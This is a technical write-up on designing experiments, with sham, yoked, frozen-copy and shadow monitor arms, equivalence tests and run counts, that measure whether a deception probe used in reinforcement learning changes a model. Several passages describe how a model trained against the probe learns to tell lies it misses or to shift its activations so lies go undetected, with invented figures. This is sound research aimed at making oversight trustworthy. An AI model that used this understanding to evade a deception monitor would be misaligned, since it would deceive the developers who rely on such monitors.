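| No instrument (Goss-Varley and colleagues) | Animals of the same kind, same tests | The operation and the electrode | Which of the two caused the harm |
| Sham operation (the zebra finch study) | Surgery and electrode placement | The current | Harm from the electrode, which both groups share |
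| Inert protein (Teng and colleagues) | Surgery, virus and a foreign protein | Calcium binding | Other differences between the two proteins |
| Light without an opsin (Stieve and colleagues) | Surgery, virus and light | The opsin | Whether making the opsin has effects of its own |
| Delayed indicator (Steinmetz and colleagues) | Genes and the adult level of indicator | The indicator during development | Side effects of the drug |
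| Second instrument (Siegle and colleagues) | The measuring device, in both groups | The indicator, in one group | Any disturbance from the electrodes |
| Mock training (Akitake and colleagues) | Stimulation, imaging and rewards | The need to use the stimulation | Attention and effort |

Each control tests one possible cause of a disturbance, so an experiment usually needs more than one. The hard part is deciding which feature of the instrument might be the cause. With GCaMP, it might be calcium binding, the burden of making a protein, or the virus that delivers it, and each possibility needs a different control.

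### Where the comparison with networks fails

Neuroscientists need all these controls partly because they can't copy a brain. They can't raise the same mouse both with and without the indicator, and even littermates, which share many genes, have different histories. Developers, by contrast, can start two runs from identical weights and give them the same data in the same order. They often need groups of runs too, but they don't have to worry that the groups differed at the start.

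An experiment also has lasting effects on the animal. A lesion is permanent, and a mouse tested with the light on remembers that test when it is tested again with the light off. Developers can restore a model from a checkpoint and run the same test under every condition, in any order. The model's weights also stay fixed during a test, whereas a brain keeps adapting.

Brains and networks differ just as much in how well they can be measured. Siegle and colleagues had two instruments that gave different results and no perfect record to check them against. In a network, software can copy every activation exactly, but researchers still have to work out what a probe's score means.

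Brain instruments also cause harm through heat, inflammation and toxicity, which have no counterpart in a network, so figures such as 19.5 mW/mm² can't guide the design of a probe. When a probe's score enters the loss, a model gets a gradient for defeating the probe, but the brains in these experiments had no such gradient for defeating their calcium indicators.

Copying also makes shadow monitors possible, which most brain experiments can't use. Siegle and colleagues came closest when they ran a simulated indicator on saved recordings, but they had to put electrodes into living mice to get those recordings. "Shadow monitor" is a working name that doesn't come from neuroscience, unlike "sham," which is an established term there.

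## Designing sham and shadow runs for model training

Because developers can copy a model exactly, they can attach a monitor one part at a time and find out which part changes the result. Suppose the team's deception probe now reads every answer the model writes during reinforcement learning, and the training program subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the probe's score passes a threshold. Six groups of runs, or arms, separate the ways this could change the model:

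| Arm | What the team attaches | What the difference from the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Nothing | – |
| Hook only | Code that copies activations and discards them | Changes in rounding, compilation and memory use |
| Detached probe | A probe that trains behind a stop-gradient; the program discards its scores | Side effects of training the probe, such as shared clipping |
| Sham monitor | Penalties that carry no information about deception | The effect of being penalised at all |
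| Frozen-copy monitor | Penalties from the real probe, reading a frozen copy of the starting model | The effect of aiming penalties at what the probe detects |
| Active monitor | Penalties from the real probe, reading the model in training | The effect of letting the model's own activations influence the score |

Each arm keeps the parts from the rows above, except that the last three take their penalties from different sources. For example, the frozen-copy monitor doesn't need a hook on the model in training, but the team should leave the hook and the detached probe running anyway. Otherwise this arm would differ from the sham monitor in two ways at once.

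The frozen copy processes the same answers as the model in training, and the probe reads only the copy's activations. A model trained against this probe can still learn to write lies that the probe misses, but the model can't lower its score by changing its own activations, as it could with the active monitor.

As with a sham operation, the differences add up to the total effect, but each part's share can depend on the order in which the team adds the parts. With ten seeds per arm, the design takes 60 runs. If short bitwise tests show that the first three arms produce identical weights, the team can train just one of them and cut the total to 40.

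A shadow monitor feeds nothing back into training, unlike the frozen-copy monitor, so the team can add it to any arm. For example, the team can save checkpoints and answers from the unmonitored run and run the probe on them later on another machine. If the real monitor only observes, the first three arms and a shadow monitor are enough.

Other instruments need small changes. For an auxiliary loss, the sham uses random labels, and there is no frozen-copy arm because no gradient can pass from the copy to the model. For steering, the sham adds a random vector, and the frozen-copy arm uses a vector computed once from the starting model.

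### Keeping everything else equal

All six arms should start from the same checkpoint, with the same seeds and the same prompts in the same order. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched their runs this way in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, so each seed gave a paired difference between two training methods. Pairing removes some of the chance variation from the comparison, but the team still needs several seeds.

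All arms should also have the same computational load. If the active monitor uses so much memory that the team has to halve the batch size, every arm should use the smaller batch. An extra run with the normal batch size can then show how the reduction affects training.

Matching compute is harder because the right match depends on the question. Singh and colleagues tested a reward that scores the steps of a solution by having the model finish each partial solution several times. These continuations made up 91% of the generated text. After equal numbers of updates, the run with this reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of ordinary training in accuracy. With equal amounts of generated text, it had completed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary training, and was 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. The team should compare runs after equal numbers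 of updates to learn what a monitor does to a model, and at equal compute to learn whether the monitor is worth the extra compute.

A good sham keeps the side effects of an intervention. Singh and colleagues also tested a filter that chose 8 of every 24 prompts to train on, so it went through the data three times as fast as ordinary training. Their control went through the data at the same speed but chose its 8 prompts at random. It performed about as well as ordinary training and 0.9 to 1.7 points worse than the filter, so the filter's gain came from which prompts it chose. A team whose monitor drops flagged answers from training needs a control that drops the same number at random.

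### Control tasks, random labels and random directions

Researchers who study probes already have a kind of sham, the control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether an accurate probe reads a property from a model's activations or simply learns the task itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. The model could not have learned these made-up labels, so they expected a probe to succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They defined selectivity as

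selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3%, so this accuracy alone would have made them look equally trustworthy. On random parts of speech, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the other scored 92.8%, which gives selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5 points.

Two papers criticize the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives a word like "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb, which makes the task unlike real language and fairly trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe scored 74.48% on random labels even though other evidence suggested it was highly selective, and questions whether control accuracy reflects only the probe.

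Control tasks also can't answer the team's main question, whether the probe changed the model. Hewitt and Liang used a model whose weights never changed, so their method shows only how much a probe can memorise. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) attached a probe to a frozen video model and attributed the structure the probe found entirely to the model. Freezing the model ensures that it didn't adapt to the probe, but the probe may still have contributed to that structure.

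The team turns a control task into a sham monitor by training a second probe on random labels and using it to set the penalties. How the team randomises the labels determines what information is removed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so its control keeps whatever position alone can predict. If lies are especially common in sales conversations, the team could shuffle its labels within each topic. The sham would then penalise sales talk more often, as the real probe might, without distinguishing lies from honest answers within a topic.

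The sham must also intervene as often and as strongly as the real monitor. A probe trained on random labels learns little, so its scores cluster together and may never reach the real probe's threshold. The team should therefore give the sham its own threshold, set to flag the same share of answers as the real probe. For an auxiliary loss with two equally common labels, the random-label loss stays near 0.69, while the real loss may fall towards zero. The sham would then keep changing the backbone long after the real probe had stopped, unless the team rescales the sham's gradient at each step to the size logged in the active run.

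For a linear probe or a steering vector, the sham can be a random vector of the same length. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the cosine between a random vector and the deception direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the two are nearly perpendicular. But activations usually vary more along some directions than others, so the random vector may produce a much narrower range of scores or a weaker steering effect. The team should therefore match the range of scores or the steering effect as well as the length.

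One random direction may also be unusual by chance. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used 1,000 random directions as a baseline and found that further training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the steering direction as along the random ones. Training a model against each of a thousand directions takes much more compute than measuring a finished model against them, so a reasonable compromise is to draw a new direction for each seed.

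### Yoked penalties

A random-label probe still applies a consistent rule, which the model can learn to satisfy. A yoked control also removes the rule, by delivering the same number of penalties as the active monitor at times unrelated to what the model does.

The method comes from research on animal learning. In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026) let eight mice earn food from two levers. Every eighth press on one lever also gave a mild shock. The researchers recorded when those shocks occurred and replayed them with the same timing while the same mouse used the other lever, regardless of what it was doing. The mice avoided only the lever whose presses caused shocks, so shocks alone were not enough to produce avoidance.

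For a language model, the team logs how many answers to each prompt the active monitor penalised. In the yoked run, the team penalises the same number of answers to that prompt, chosen at random. Matching the count for each prompt matters because training compares answers within a group that share a prompt. If four answers in a group earn 1, 1, 0 and 0 and each loses a point, the group's average also falls by a point, so their advantages stay the same. If the four penalties were instead spread over four groups, one in each, they would change the advantages in all four groups.

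Random penalties can change a model even though they carry no information about deception. Many training programs divide each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. In the group of four above, this puts the advantage of correct answers 2 above that of incorrect ones. Subtracting 1 from the reward of a randomly chosen answer reduces this gap to about 1.5 on average, which weakens the signal about the task. Mao and colleagues found that fully random rewards changed average accuracy by −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve checkpoints of one model.

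Yoked treatment affects animals too. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes experiments in which rats that had received shocks regardless of their actions later failed to learn when they could control the shocks, while rats with no earlier shocks did learn. The team should therefore measure the sham monitor's effect against the detached probe rather than assume it is zero.

A yoked control can also resemble the real treatment by chance. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* points out this problem for teaching experiments. If the active monitor flags seven of eight answers, any random choice of seven will include at least six of the same answers. The comparison is most informative when the monitor flags fewer than half of the answers in each group.

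Pigeon experiments point to a further limitation. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* notes that animals vary their behaviour more when an action stops earning rewards. Yoked animals don't experience this, because no particular action consistently stops earning them rewards. But a model that loses points whenever it lies may start trying new kinds of answer, as it might if the team consistently penalised anything else. The random-label probe can reproduce this pressure because it applies a consistent but irrelevant rule, so a team with the resources for two sham arms should run both.

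### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. We assume that the team trained enough models in each arm for a 2-point difference to be real, used a yoked control as the sham, and identified lies without the probe. The third column of figures shows how many of the finished model's lies a probe fitted before the run would catch.

| Arm | Answers that are lies | Problems solved | Lies caught | What the change from the row above suggests |
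|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 20% | 62% | 90% | – |
| Hook only | 20% | 62% | 90% | The hook has no visible effect |
| Detached probe | 20% | 60% | 90% | Training the probe affects the backbone through a side path |
| Sham monitor | 24% | 55% | 89% | Random penalties weaken learning and increase lying |
| Frozen-copy monitor | 9% | 56% | 70% | Aimed penalties greatly reduce lying, but more of the remaining lies escape the probe |
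| Active monitor | 14% | 56% | 35% | Reading live activations brings back some lying and makes most lies undetectable to the probe |

A team that ran only the first and last arms would conclude that the monitor cut lying by 6 points. The full set of arms shows that penalising the model at all raised lying by 4 points, aiming the penalties lowered it by 15, and reading the live model raised it by 5. Undetected lies rose from 2% of all answers without a monitor to about 9% with the active one.

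The 2-point loss in problems solved under the detached probe might come from shared clipping, which the team could remove. The results also suggest that if the probe read a frozen copy of the model instead of the live one, fewer lies would remain and the probe would catch more of them.

The sham monitor helps explain the last row. The models trained with it also changed under penalties, but the probe still detected 89% of their lies, so training under penalties does not by itself stop the probe from working. The models trained with the active monitor may have changed their activations or may tell different lies. The team can measure representation drift to distinguish these explanations.

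### The removal test

After training, the team tests the model with the monitor on and with it off. If the monitor only reads activations, the answers should be identical, and any difference means that the monitor's hook is changing the model's computations.

Steering gives more interesting results. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the team adds an honesty vector to the activations and measures how often models lie:

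| | Tested with the vector off | Tested with the vector on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without it | 20% | 8% |
| Trained with it | 30% | 8% |

With the vector on, the two models look equally honest. With it off, the model trained with it lies more than the one that never had it, which shows that they learned different things. But removing any vector a model has adapted to may disrupt it, so the team should repeat the test on models trained with a random vector. If those models' rate of lying rises from 20% to 28% when the team removes the random vector, most of the apparent effect has little to do with honesty. The team can also train both original models a little further with the vector off to see whether the difference fades.

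A penalty acts only during training, so the team has no penalty to switch off when it tests the finished model. The team can still vary any sign of monitoring in the prompt, or continue training without penalties and measure how quickly lying returns.

### A sham that leaks information

Suppose the team wants its sham labels to look more realistic than coin flips. It adds an extra output layer to the active model, with no task and no training, and trains the sham model to reproduce that layer's outputs as an auxiliary task. These outputs look like noise to a person, but they can teach the sham model what the active model has learned.

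In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in networks that recognise handwritten digits. A teacher network learned the digits, and a student with the same initial weights learned only to match the teacher's unused "ghost" outputs on random noise. The student recognised digits far better than chance, though it had never trained on one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three such outputs were enough for over 50% accuracy, where chance is 10%.

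The ghost outputs depend on layers that the teacher changed while learning digits, so matching them pushes the student's layers in a similar direction. For a simplified case with one training step each, Li and colleagues derive the change in the student's digit outputs as approximately

Δz ≈ η · η_T · M Mᵀ · u

Here η and η_T are the two learning rates, u is the direction that would improve the answer, and M depends on the layers that the two outputs share. The overlap between Δz and u is proportional to uᵀM Mᵀu, which equals |Mᵀu|² and so can't be negative. To this approximation, matching the ghost outputs either helps with the digits or has no effect on them.

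The team's sham and active models also start from the same weights, so the leak would make the models more alike and make the real monitor's effect look smaller than it is. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the transfer requires a shared starting point, and shuffling the data eliminates it. If the sham had different starting weights, the arms would no longer be matched, so it is better to draw the labels from a random number generator.

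Developers can also leak information into a sham run. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards give a model no information about which answers are correct, provided that each reward is independent of the prompt, the answer and the earlier training, and that no training decision depends on correctness. A team that picks the sham checkpoint with the fewest lies breaks the equivalent condition for deception. Strictly, a yoked control breaks it too, because its counts contain information about which prompts tend to attract lies, though not about which answers were lies.

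### A shadow copy that falls out of step

To avoid touching the real run, the team might train a second copy of the model on the same answers, attach the probe to the copy, and treat the readings as if they came from the original. This works only while the two models stay identical. Once they differ at all, the copy is at a particular disadvantage in reinforcement learning, because it learns from answers that another model wrote.

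In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks to play Atari games. Both networks trained on the same data in the same order, but they started from different weights, and only one, the active network, chose the moves. The passive network generally failed to learn to play well. Across 57 games, the two networks preferred different moves in more than 75% of situations on average.

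Identical starting weights did not solve the problem. In another version, the researchers copied a trained player, froze the original, and trained the copy on games that the original continued to play. The copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. A network that plays for itself tries the moves it overrates and learns from the results, but the copy never got that correction. Language models learn differently from these game players, so the effect may be smaller for them, but a copied language model could still come to favour answers that it never writes and no grader marks.

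The remedy is to copy the weights instead of training a second model. The team loads a checkpoint from the real run, feeds it the saved answers using the same software and settings, and checks that the token probabilities match those the training program recorded at that step. The readings then describe the real model at that checkpoint, but not between checkpoints. A frozen copy of the starting model would not work, because its activations show how the model would have processed the text before the run began.

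## Choosing measures and the number of runs

A team can use sham and shadow arms to find out which part of a monitor changed the models, but only on the measures it chooses, and only if it trains enough models to tell an effect from chance. It should choose the measures and the number of runs before training starts.

### From task score to internal structure

The score on the training task is the easiest measure to collect, but it misses more than any other measure. Feng and colleagues' models differed far more in how often they admitted failure than in how many puzzles they solved.

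Behaviour on inputs unlike those used in training (outside the training distribution) is closer to what the team cares about. For the deception probe, this might mean testing new topics, or prompts that give the model a different reason to lie. These tests cover only the situations the team thinks of, and an average over them can hide changes in opposite directions. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, compared a new method of training image models with another, scoring how well each model recognised unfamiliar kinds of picture. The averages over five test sets differed by only 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the new method was 0.028 ahead on one set and 0.012 behind on another.

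Disagreement, the share of questions that two models answer differently, catches changes that cancel out in an average. It needs a baseline, because two unmonitored models also disagree:

excess = D(monitored, unmonitored) − ½ [D(monitored, monitored) + D(unmonitored, unmonitored)]

Each D is an average over pairs of different runs, so the expected excess is zero if the probe only changes which seed leads to which model. The team can estimate how large an excess could arise by chance by shuffling the labels "monitored" and "unmonitored" among the runs many times and recomputing the excess each time.

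The excess is not very sensitive. If 50% of the unmonitored models and 60% of the monitored ones answer yes for each yes-or-no question, the excess is only 1 percentage point. Disagreement also ignores how confident the models are, so Summers and Dinneen added two measures that use the full outputs: the correlation between two models' outputs, which was about 0.87, and the accuracy gained by averaging those outputs, which was about 1.8 points. Averaging identical models would gain nothing.

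Models can also give similar outputs while representing their inputs differently (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*). This matters to a team that wants its probes to keep working. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of how similar two models' representations are, uses the same prompts for both models. For each model, it computes how similar the activations are for every pair of prompts, then compares the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical except for an overall scale factor.

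Too few prompts can make a CKA score misleadingly high. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score for unrelated representations grows with the number of activations relative to the number of prompts. For pure noise with *d* activations and *n* prompts, it is roughly d/(d + n). With 4,096 activations and 1,000 prompts, that is 0.80, so a real change could look small. To correct for this, they shuffle the prompts in one model, recompute the score many times, and count only similarity above what shuffling produces. They also warn that searching many pairs of layers for the best match inflates the score, so the team should choose the layers beforehand.

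Even a corrected score is hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. They can also differ considerably from the results of stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another to test whether the combination still works. The team can at least compare the CKA between arms with the CKA between unmonitored runs.

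A more direct check is to fit probes on the starting model, keep them out of training, and apply them unchanged to the finished models. Wong and colleagues describe a run whose outputs looked clean even though the probe had become much worse at recognising recorded examples of cheating. Such a drop may mean only that the model now encodes the information differently, so the team should also fit a fresh probe on the finished model's activations. Probes can reveal changes only in the properties they were built to read.

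Estimates of effective complexity describe how much of its capacity a network uses. One counts the directions along which the network's activations vary appreciably. Another measures how much noise can be added to the weights before the loss rises. Such estimates might show that a monitor has pushed the model towards a simpler solution, but they can miss changes in what the model computes, because two models of equal complexity can compute entirely different things. The estimates are best kept for exploration, since it is hard to say how large a difference in complexity would matter.

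### A test can change the model too

Some tests train the model further and infer from the result what it knew beforehand. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this can mislead. They tested whether a 109-million-parameter transformer that had learned to predict planetary orbits represented the force of gravity.

A linear probe on the frozen model's activations predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91 across 50 test sets unlike the training data. A probe on the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so the model's computation accounted for much of the first probe's accuracy. The researchers then repeated an earlier test that fine-tunes every weight on a small set of force data. The fine-tuned model's correlation was 0.05, which would suggest that the original had learned nothing about gravity.

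The fine-tuning damaged the representations it was meant to measure. CKA similarity between the original and fine-tuned models stayed near 1 in the early layers but fell below 0.2 in some deep ones. Neurons in those deep layers carried less information about speed and distance, but roughly the same amount about mass. Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

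Testing a model by fully fine-tuning it can also make it look better than it is. In one test on simulated supernovae, the model predicted the explosions poorly, and a probe trained on the frozen model had an average error of 140%. After full fine-tuning, the error was 18%, because the model had learned the task during the test.

Frozen linear probes can miss information that a model stores in a nonlinear form. Fine-tuning shows what a model learns easily from a little more data, which the team may want to know about lying. If so, it should take the frozen measurements first, fine-tune only copies of the models, treat both arms identically, and report the result as the effect of further training.

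### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the team trains three models per arm, runs an ordinary significance test on their scores, and finds no significant difference. The probe may have no effect, or three models may be too few to reveal one. A team that wanted to find no effect would be more likely to get that result if it trained fewer models.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing instead. The team first sets an equivalence margin δ, the largest difference it would consider negligible. It then assumes that the probe does matter and tries to refute that with two one-sided tests:

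1. Test the hypothesis that the probe raises the average score by δ or more.
2. Test the hypothesis that the probe lowers it by δ or more.

If the team can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, it can conclude that the effect is smaller than δ. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end. Drug regulators use the same rule for generic medicines, requiring the 90% interval for the ratio between the generic and the original to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

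If the team measures a tiny effect very precisely, the difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. If the confidence interval crosses that margin, the team hasn't shown that the probe is harmless, whether or not the difference is significant.

### How many runs

Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs per arm when the true difference is zero:

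n ≥ 2σ² (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

As before, σ is the standard deviation between runs. For a 5% level, z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power (an 80% chance of passing), z₂ is 1.282, because the 20% chance of failing is split between the two ends.

Take σ = 0.23 percentage points, the spread in accuracy among Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers when only their starting weights varied, and a margin of 0.2 points:

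n ≥ 2 × 0.0529 × 8.564 / 0.04 = 22.65

The team therefore needs about 23 runs per arm. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.068 points, so its 90% interval extends 0.11 points on either side. The probe passes if the observed difference is below about 0.09 points. Halving the margin to 0.1 points would require four times as many runs, about 91 per arm. With fewer than 8 runs per arm, the interval would typically be too wide to fit inside the 0.2-point margin even if the two averages were identical.

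This calculation uses a normal approximation, and having to estimate σ adds about one run. The calculation also assumes a true difference of zero, which matters far more. If the probe changes accuracy by 0.1 points, half the margin, a comparison with 23 runs per arm would pass only 43% of the time, and the team would need 66 per arm for 80% power.

Knopov had earlier compared the image models using two runs per method and an equivalence margin of 0.01, and failed to show equivalence. According to estimates in the later analysis, two identical methods would have passed that test only about 3% of the time. Reaching 80% power would have required 12 runs per method if the methods were truly equal, and about 42 runs per method if the true difference was the one observed.

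The standard deviations reported for other kinds of training show how quickly the cost can rise:

| Measure | Standard deviation between runs | Margin | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a small image classifier | 0.23 points | 0.2 points | 23 |
| The same | 0.23 points | 0.1 points | 91 |
| Accuracy of the model fine-tuned to reason in Greek | 4.4 points | 5 points | 14 |
| The same | 4.4 points | 2 points | 83 |
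| Rate of admitting failure in Feng and colleagues' small model | 18.9 points | 5 points | 245 |

The behaviour most relevant to safety requires the most runs to test here. A team that can't do 245 runs per arm can accept a wider margin or look for a less variable measure, but it can't claim equivalence within 5 points.

The team should estimate σ with a pilot of about five runs per arm and leave those runs out of the final test. A small pilot often underestimates σ. When Knopov and Shvai tried the procedure on a collection of 1,000 image classifiers trained from different seeds, experiments planned for 80% power achieved 60% to 66%. Using an upper 80% confidence limit for the variance raised the power to 78% to 80%. With five pilot runs per arm, this limit is 1.74 times the pilot variance, which raises the requirement in the worked example from 23 runs to 40. Knopov and Shvai also advise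 using at least five runs per arm even if the formula gives fewer.

More test questions can replace some of these runs, but only if evaluation noise is a large part of σ. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a preregistered comparison of two kinds of game-playing network over 30 seeds, separates real differences between seeds from evaluation noise. The team can do the same by testing each model several times. If repeated tests of one model vary by 1 point and different models vary by 4, better evaluation will barely reduce σ.

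### Rare failures

An average can look safe because the sample contains no collapsed runs. Suppose the probe gives each run a one-in-ten chance of collapsing and losing 20 points. Its average effect is then a loss of 2 points, ten times the 0.2-point margin. But there is a 35% chance that none of ten monitored runs will collapse, and the probe may then pass the equivalence test easily. Knopov and Shvai warn about this case and recommend treating the frequency of failures as a separate quantity.

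If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* runs fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 10 monitored runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and below 1% takes 299. Comparing two arms is harder still. With ten runs in each and no failures in the unmonitored arm, the monitored arm would need five failures for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided exact test.

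Extra prompts don't solve this problem, because they only test the same ten models more thoroughly. The team can get more information from each run by recording warning signs, such as loss spikes, that may be more common than outright failure. It should never exclude a failed run from the analysis by calling the failure an accident, since the monitor may have caused the failure.

### Pairing by seed

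If both arms use the same seeds, the team can subtract each unmonitored score from its monitored partner before averaging. With equal spread in both arms, the standard error of the average difference is

σ √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

where ρ is the correlation between partners. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed, zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it.

Pairing runs by seed can make estimates much more precise. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained simulated governments with and without a basic income on 22 shared seeds, and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between paired runs. For one training objective, pairing narrowed the 95% interval for the effect on wealth inequality from [−0.097, 0.018] to [−0.052, −0.027]. Sharma suggests that each seed tended to lead to the same kind of tax policy in both arms.

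In neural network training, runs that share a seed often don't have correlated results. When Knopov and Shvai matched small image classifiers by seed, the correlations in two comparisons were −0.23 and −0.44. Each comparison had only ten pairs, so these values could be chance, but there was no sign that matching helped. Paired runs have more in common when they start from the same trained checkpoint. When 25 pre-trained language models were each fine-tuned at two learning rates, the correlation between the paired results on one task was 0.48.

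The team should therefore plan as if ρ were zero unless its pilot shows otherwise. If the team matches the seeds, it should analyse the results as pairs, because ignoring a negative correlation makes the confidence interval too narrow.

### Several measures and one set of margins

The problem with testing many measures depends on the claim. To claim that the probe is harmless on all six of its measures, the team needs every one to pass, so it can test each at the 5% level without correction. But requiring all six to pass reduces power. If the measures are independent and each has an 80% chance of passing, all six pass only 26% of the time. In the worked example, reaching 80% power for the whole set would take 37 runs per arm instead of 23.

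If the team instead reports whichever measures pass, it needs a correction, because each added test gives another measure the opportunity to pass by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of measures tested. The team also needs a correction when it searches many measures for signs of harm.

The team should write down the measures, margins, number of runs and rules for handling failures before it sees any results. In Knopov and Shvai's comparison of the two learning rates, for example, accuracy on that task differed by 0.84 points, with a 90% interval from 0.67 to 1.01. The two rates are equivalent within a 2-point margin but not within a 1-point margin, which the interval exceeds by 0.01 points. A team that chose its margin after seeing these results could have reported either conclusion.

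A margin should be the smallest difference that would change a decision, and it will vary between measures. The team might tolerate a 1-point change in problems solved but only a 0.2-point change in undetected lies. Nobody knows what a given difference in CKA means for behaviour, so it may be more honest to report the interval for CKA without a verdict.

Two arms can have equivalent averages but different spreads, so the spread needs its own test. With 23 runs per arm, one arm's standard deviation would have to be about 1.5 times the other's for the difference to be significant.

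### When the team can afford only one full run

Developers of the largest models can rarely train even two complete copies, let alone 46. They could instead branch short monitored and unmonitored runs from checkpoints of the main run. Running two of each from each of ten checkpoints, with each run lasting 5% of full training, would use as much compute as two full runs. The team should average the differences between monitored and unmonitored runs within each checkpoint and treat the ten averages as the sample, because branches from the same checkpoint are not independent.

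Branching can detect the probe's effect only if the effect appears within the length of a branch. A model that takes half of training to learn to evade the probe would look unaffected in a shorter branch. The results also generalize only if the main run is typical. In Knopov and Shvai's analysis of 125 fine-tuned language models, the pre-training seed accounted for 38% of the variance between runs on two tasks and 13% on a third. Branches from a single main run leave out this variation.

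The other substitute is to train smaller models from start to finish. If a team trains each model on data in proportion to its size, compute grows with roughly the square of the size, so 46 runs at a tenth of the size take a little under half the compute of one full run. These runs cover all of training and many seeds, but the team has to assume that the effect carries over to the larger model. Wong and colleagues, who trained only a 4-billion-parameter model, caution that larger ones may behave in more sophisticated ways. The team can test the assumption by repeating the comparison at several sizes. If the effect grows with size, a negligible result at the smallest size doesn't show that the effect is negligible in the full-size model.

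Small models also can't reproduce the full run's arithmetic, since they may use different kernels and fit on fewer GPUs. The team needs to run the bitwise test on the full-size program to check that arithmetic.

The two substitutes fail in different ways, so a team that has the resources for both should use both, and then predict a range for the full run's scores before it finishes. If a score falls outside the range, the team has a reason to investigate the probe. Otherwise, the result is weak evidence that the probe did nothing, because it comes from a single run.

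## Judging auxiliary losses

If a monitor adds a loss whose gradient reaches the backbone, the weights will differ from those of an unmonitored run after the first update in which that gradient isn't zero. The team doesn't need a bitwise test to know this, but it still has to find out how large the change is, which way it goes, and whether any other extra loss would have done the same.

The team could add either of two losses based on the deception probe, and they would change the model in different ways. The first is the probe's classification error, which falls when lies and honest answers become easier to tell apart. The second is the probe's score, which falls when the activations look honest, whether or not the answer is honest. A stop-gradient would prevent both losses from changing the backbone, but the second loss is meant to change it.

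### Agreement and conflict between gradients

Let g_t be the gradient of the task loss over the weights that both losses affect, and g_a the gradient of the auxiliary loss. With learning rate η and auxiliary weight λ, one small step of plain gradient descent changes the task loss by about

ΔL_task ≈ −η (|g_t|² + λ g_t · g_a)

The sign of the last term depends on the angle φ between the gradients:

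cos φ = (g_t · g_a) / (|g_t| |g_a|)

Below 90° the auxiliary loss speeds up learning of the task, and above 90° it slows it down. Suppose a network has two shared weights, the task gradient is (2, 0), and λ is 1:

| Auxiliary gradient | Angle | Combined gradient | Fall in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (2, 0) | 4η |
| (1, 1) | 45° | (3, 1) | 6η |
| (0, 1) | 90° | (2, 1) | 4η |
| (−1, 1) | 135° | (1, 1) | 2η |

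In the last row, doubling λ would stop progress on the task altogether, and a still larger λ would make the task loss rise.

The 90° row matters most for judging a monitor. The task loss falls exactly as fast as it would without the auxiliary loss, but the second weight now moves too. A large network can usually do its task equally well in many ways, and an auxiliary loss can favour some of them over others without changing the task score.

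Some training programs remove the part of the auxiliary gradient that opposes the task. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) gives the rule for cases where g_t · g_a is negative:

g_a′ = g_a − (g_a · g_t / |g_t|²) g_t

This correction turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1). It restores the full 4η but leaves the sideways movement, so it protects the task score but not the learned solution. *Lantern* (2026), on simulating particle detectors, describes a stricter rule that reduces the auxiliary loss's influence on the step's direction once the angle passes 120° and removes it above 150°.

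The team can log the angle between the two losses' gradients at each step to see how often they conflict. *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026) describes a video generator trained with an extra loss for tracking points across frames. Late in training, the two gradients conflicted in 41%, 58% and 53% of updates across three seeds, while the average cosine between them stayed within 0.004 of zero. The paper concludes that an average near zero doesn't show that two losses are compatible.

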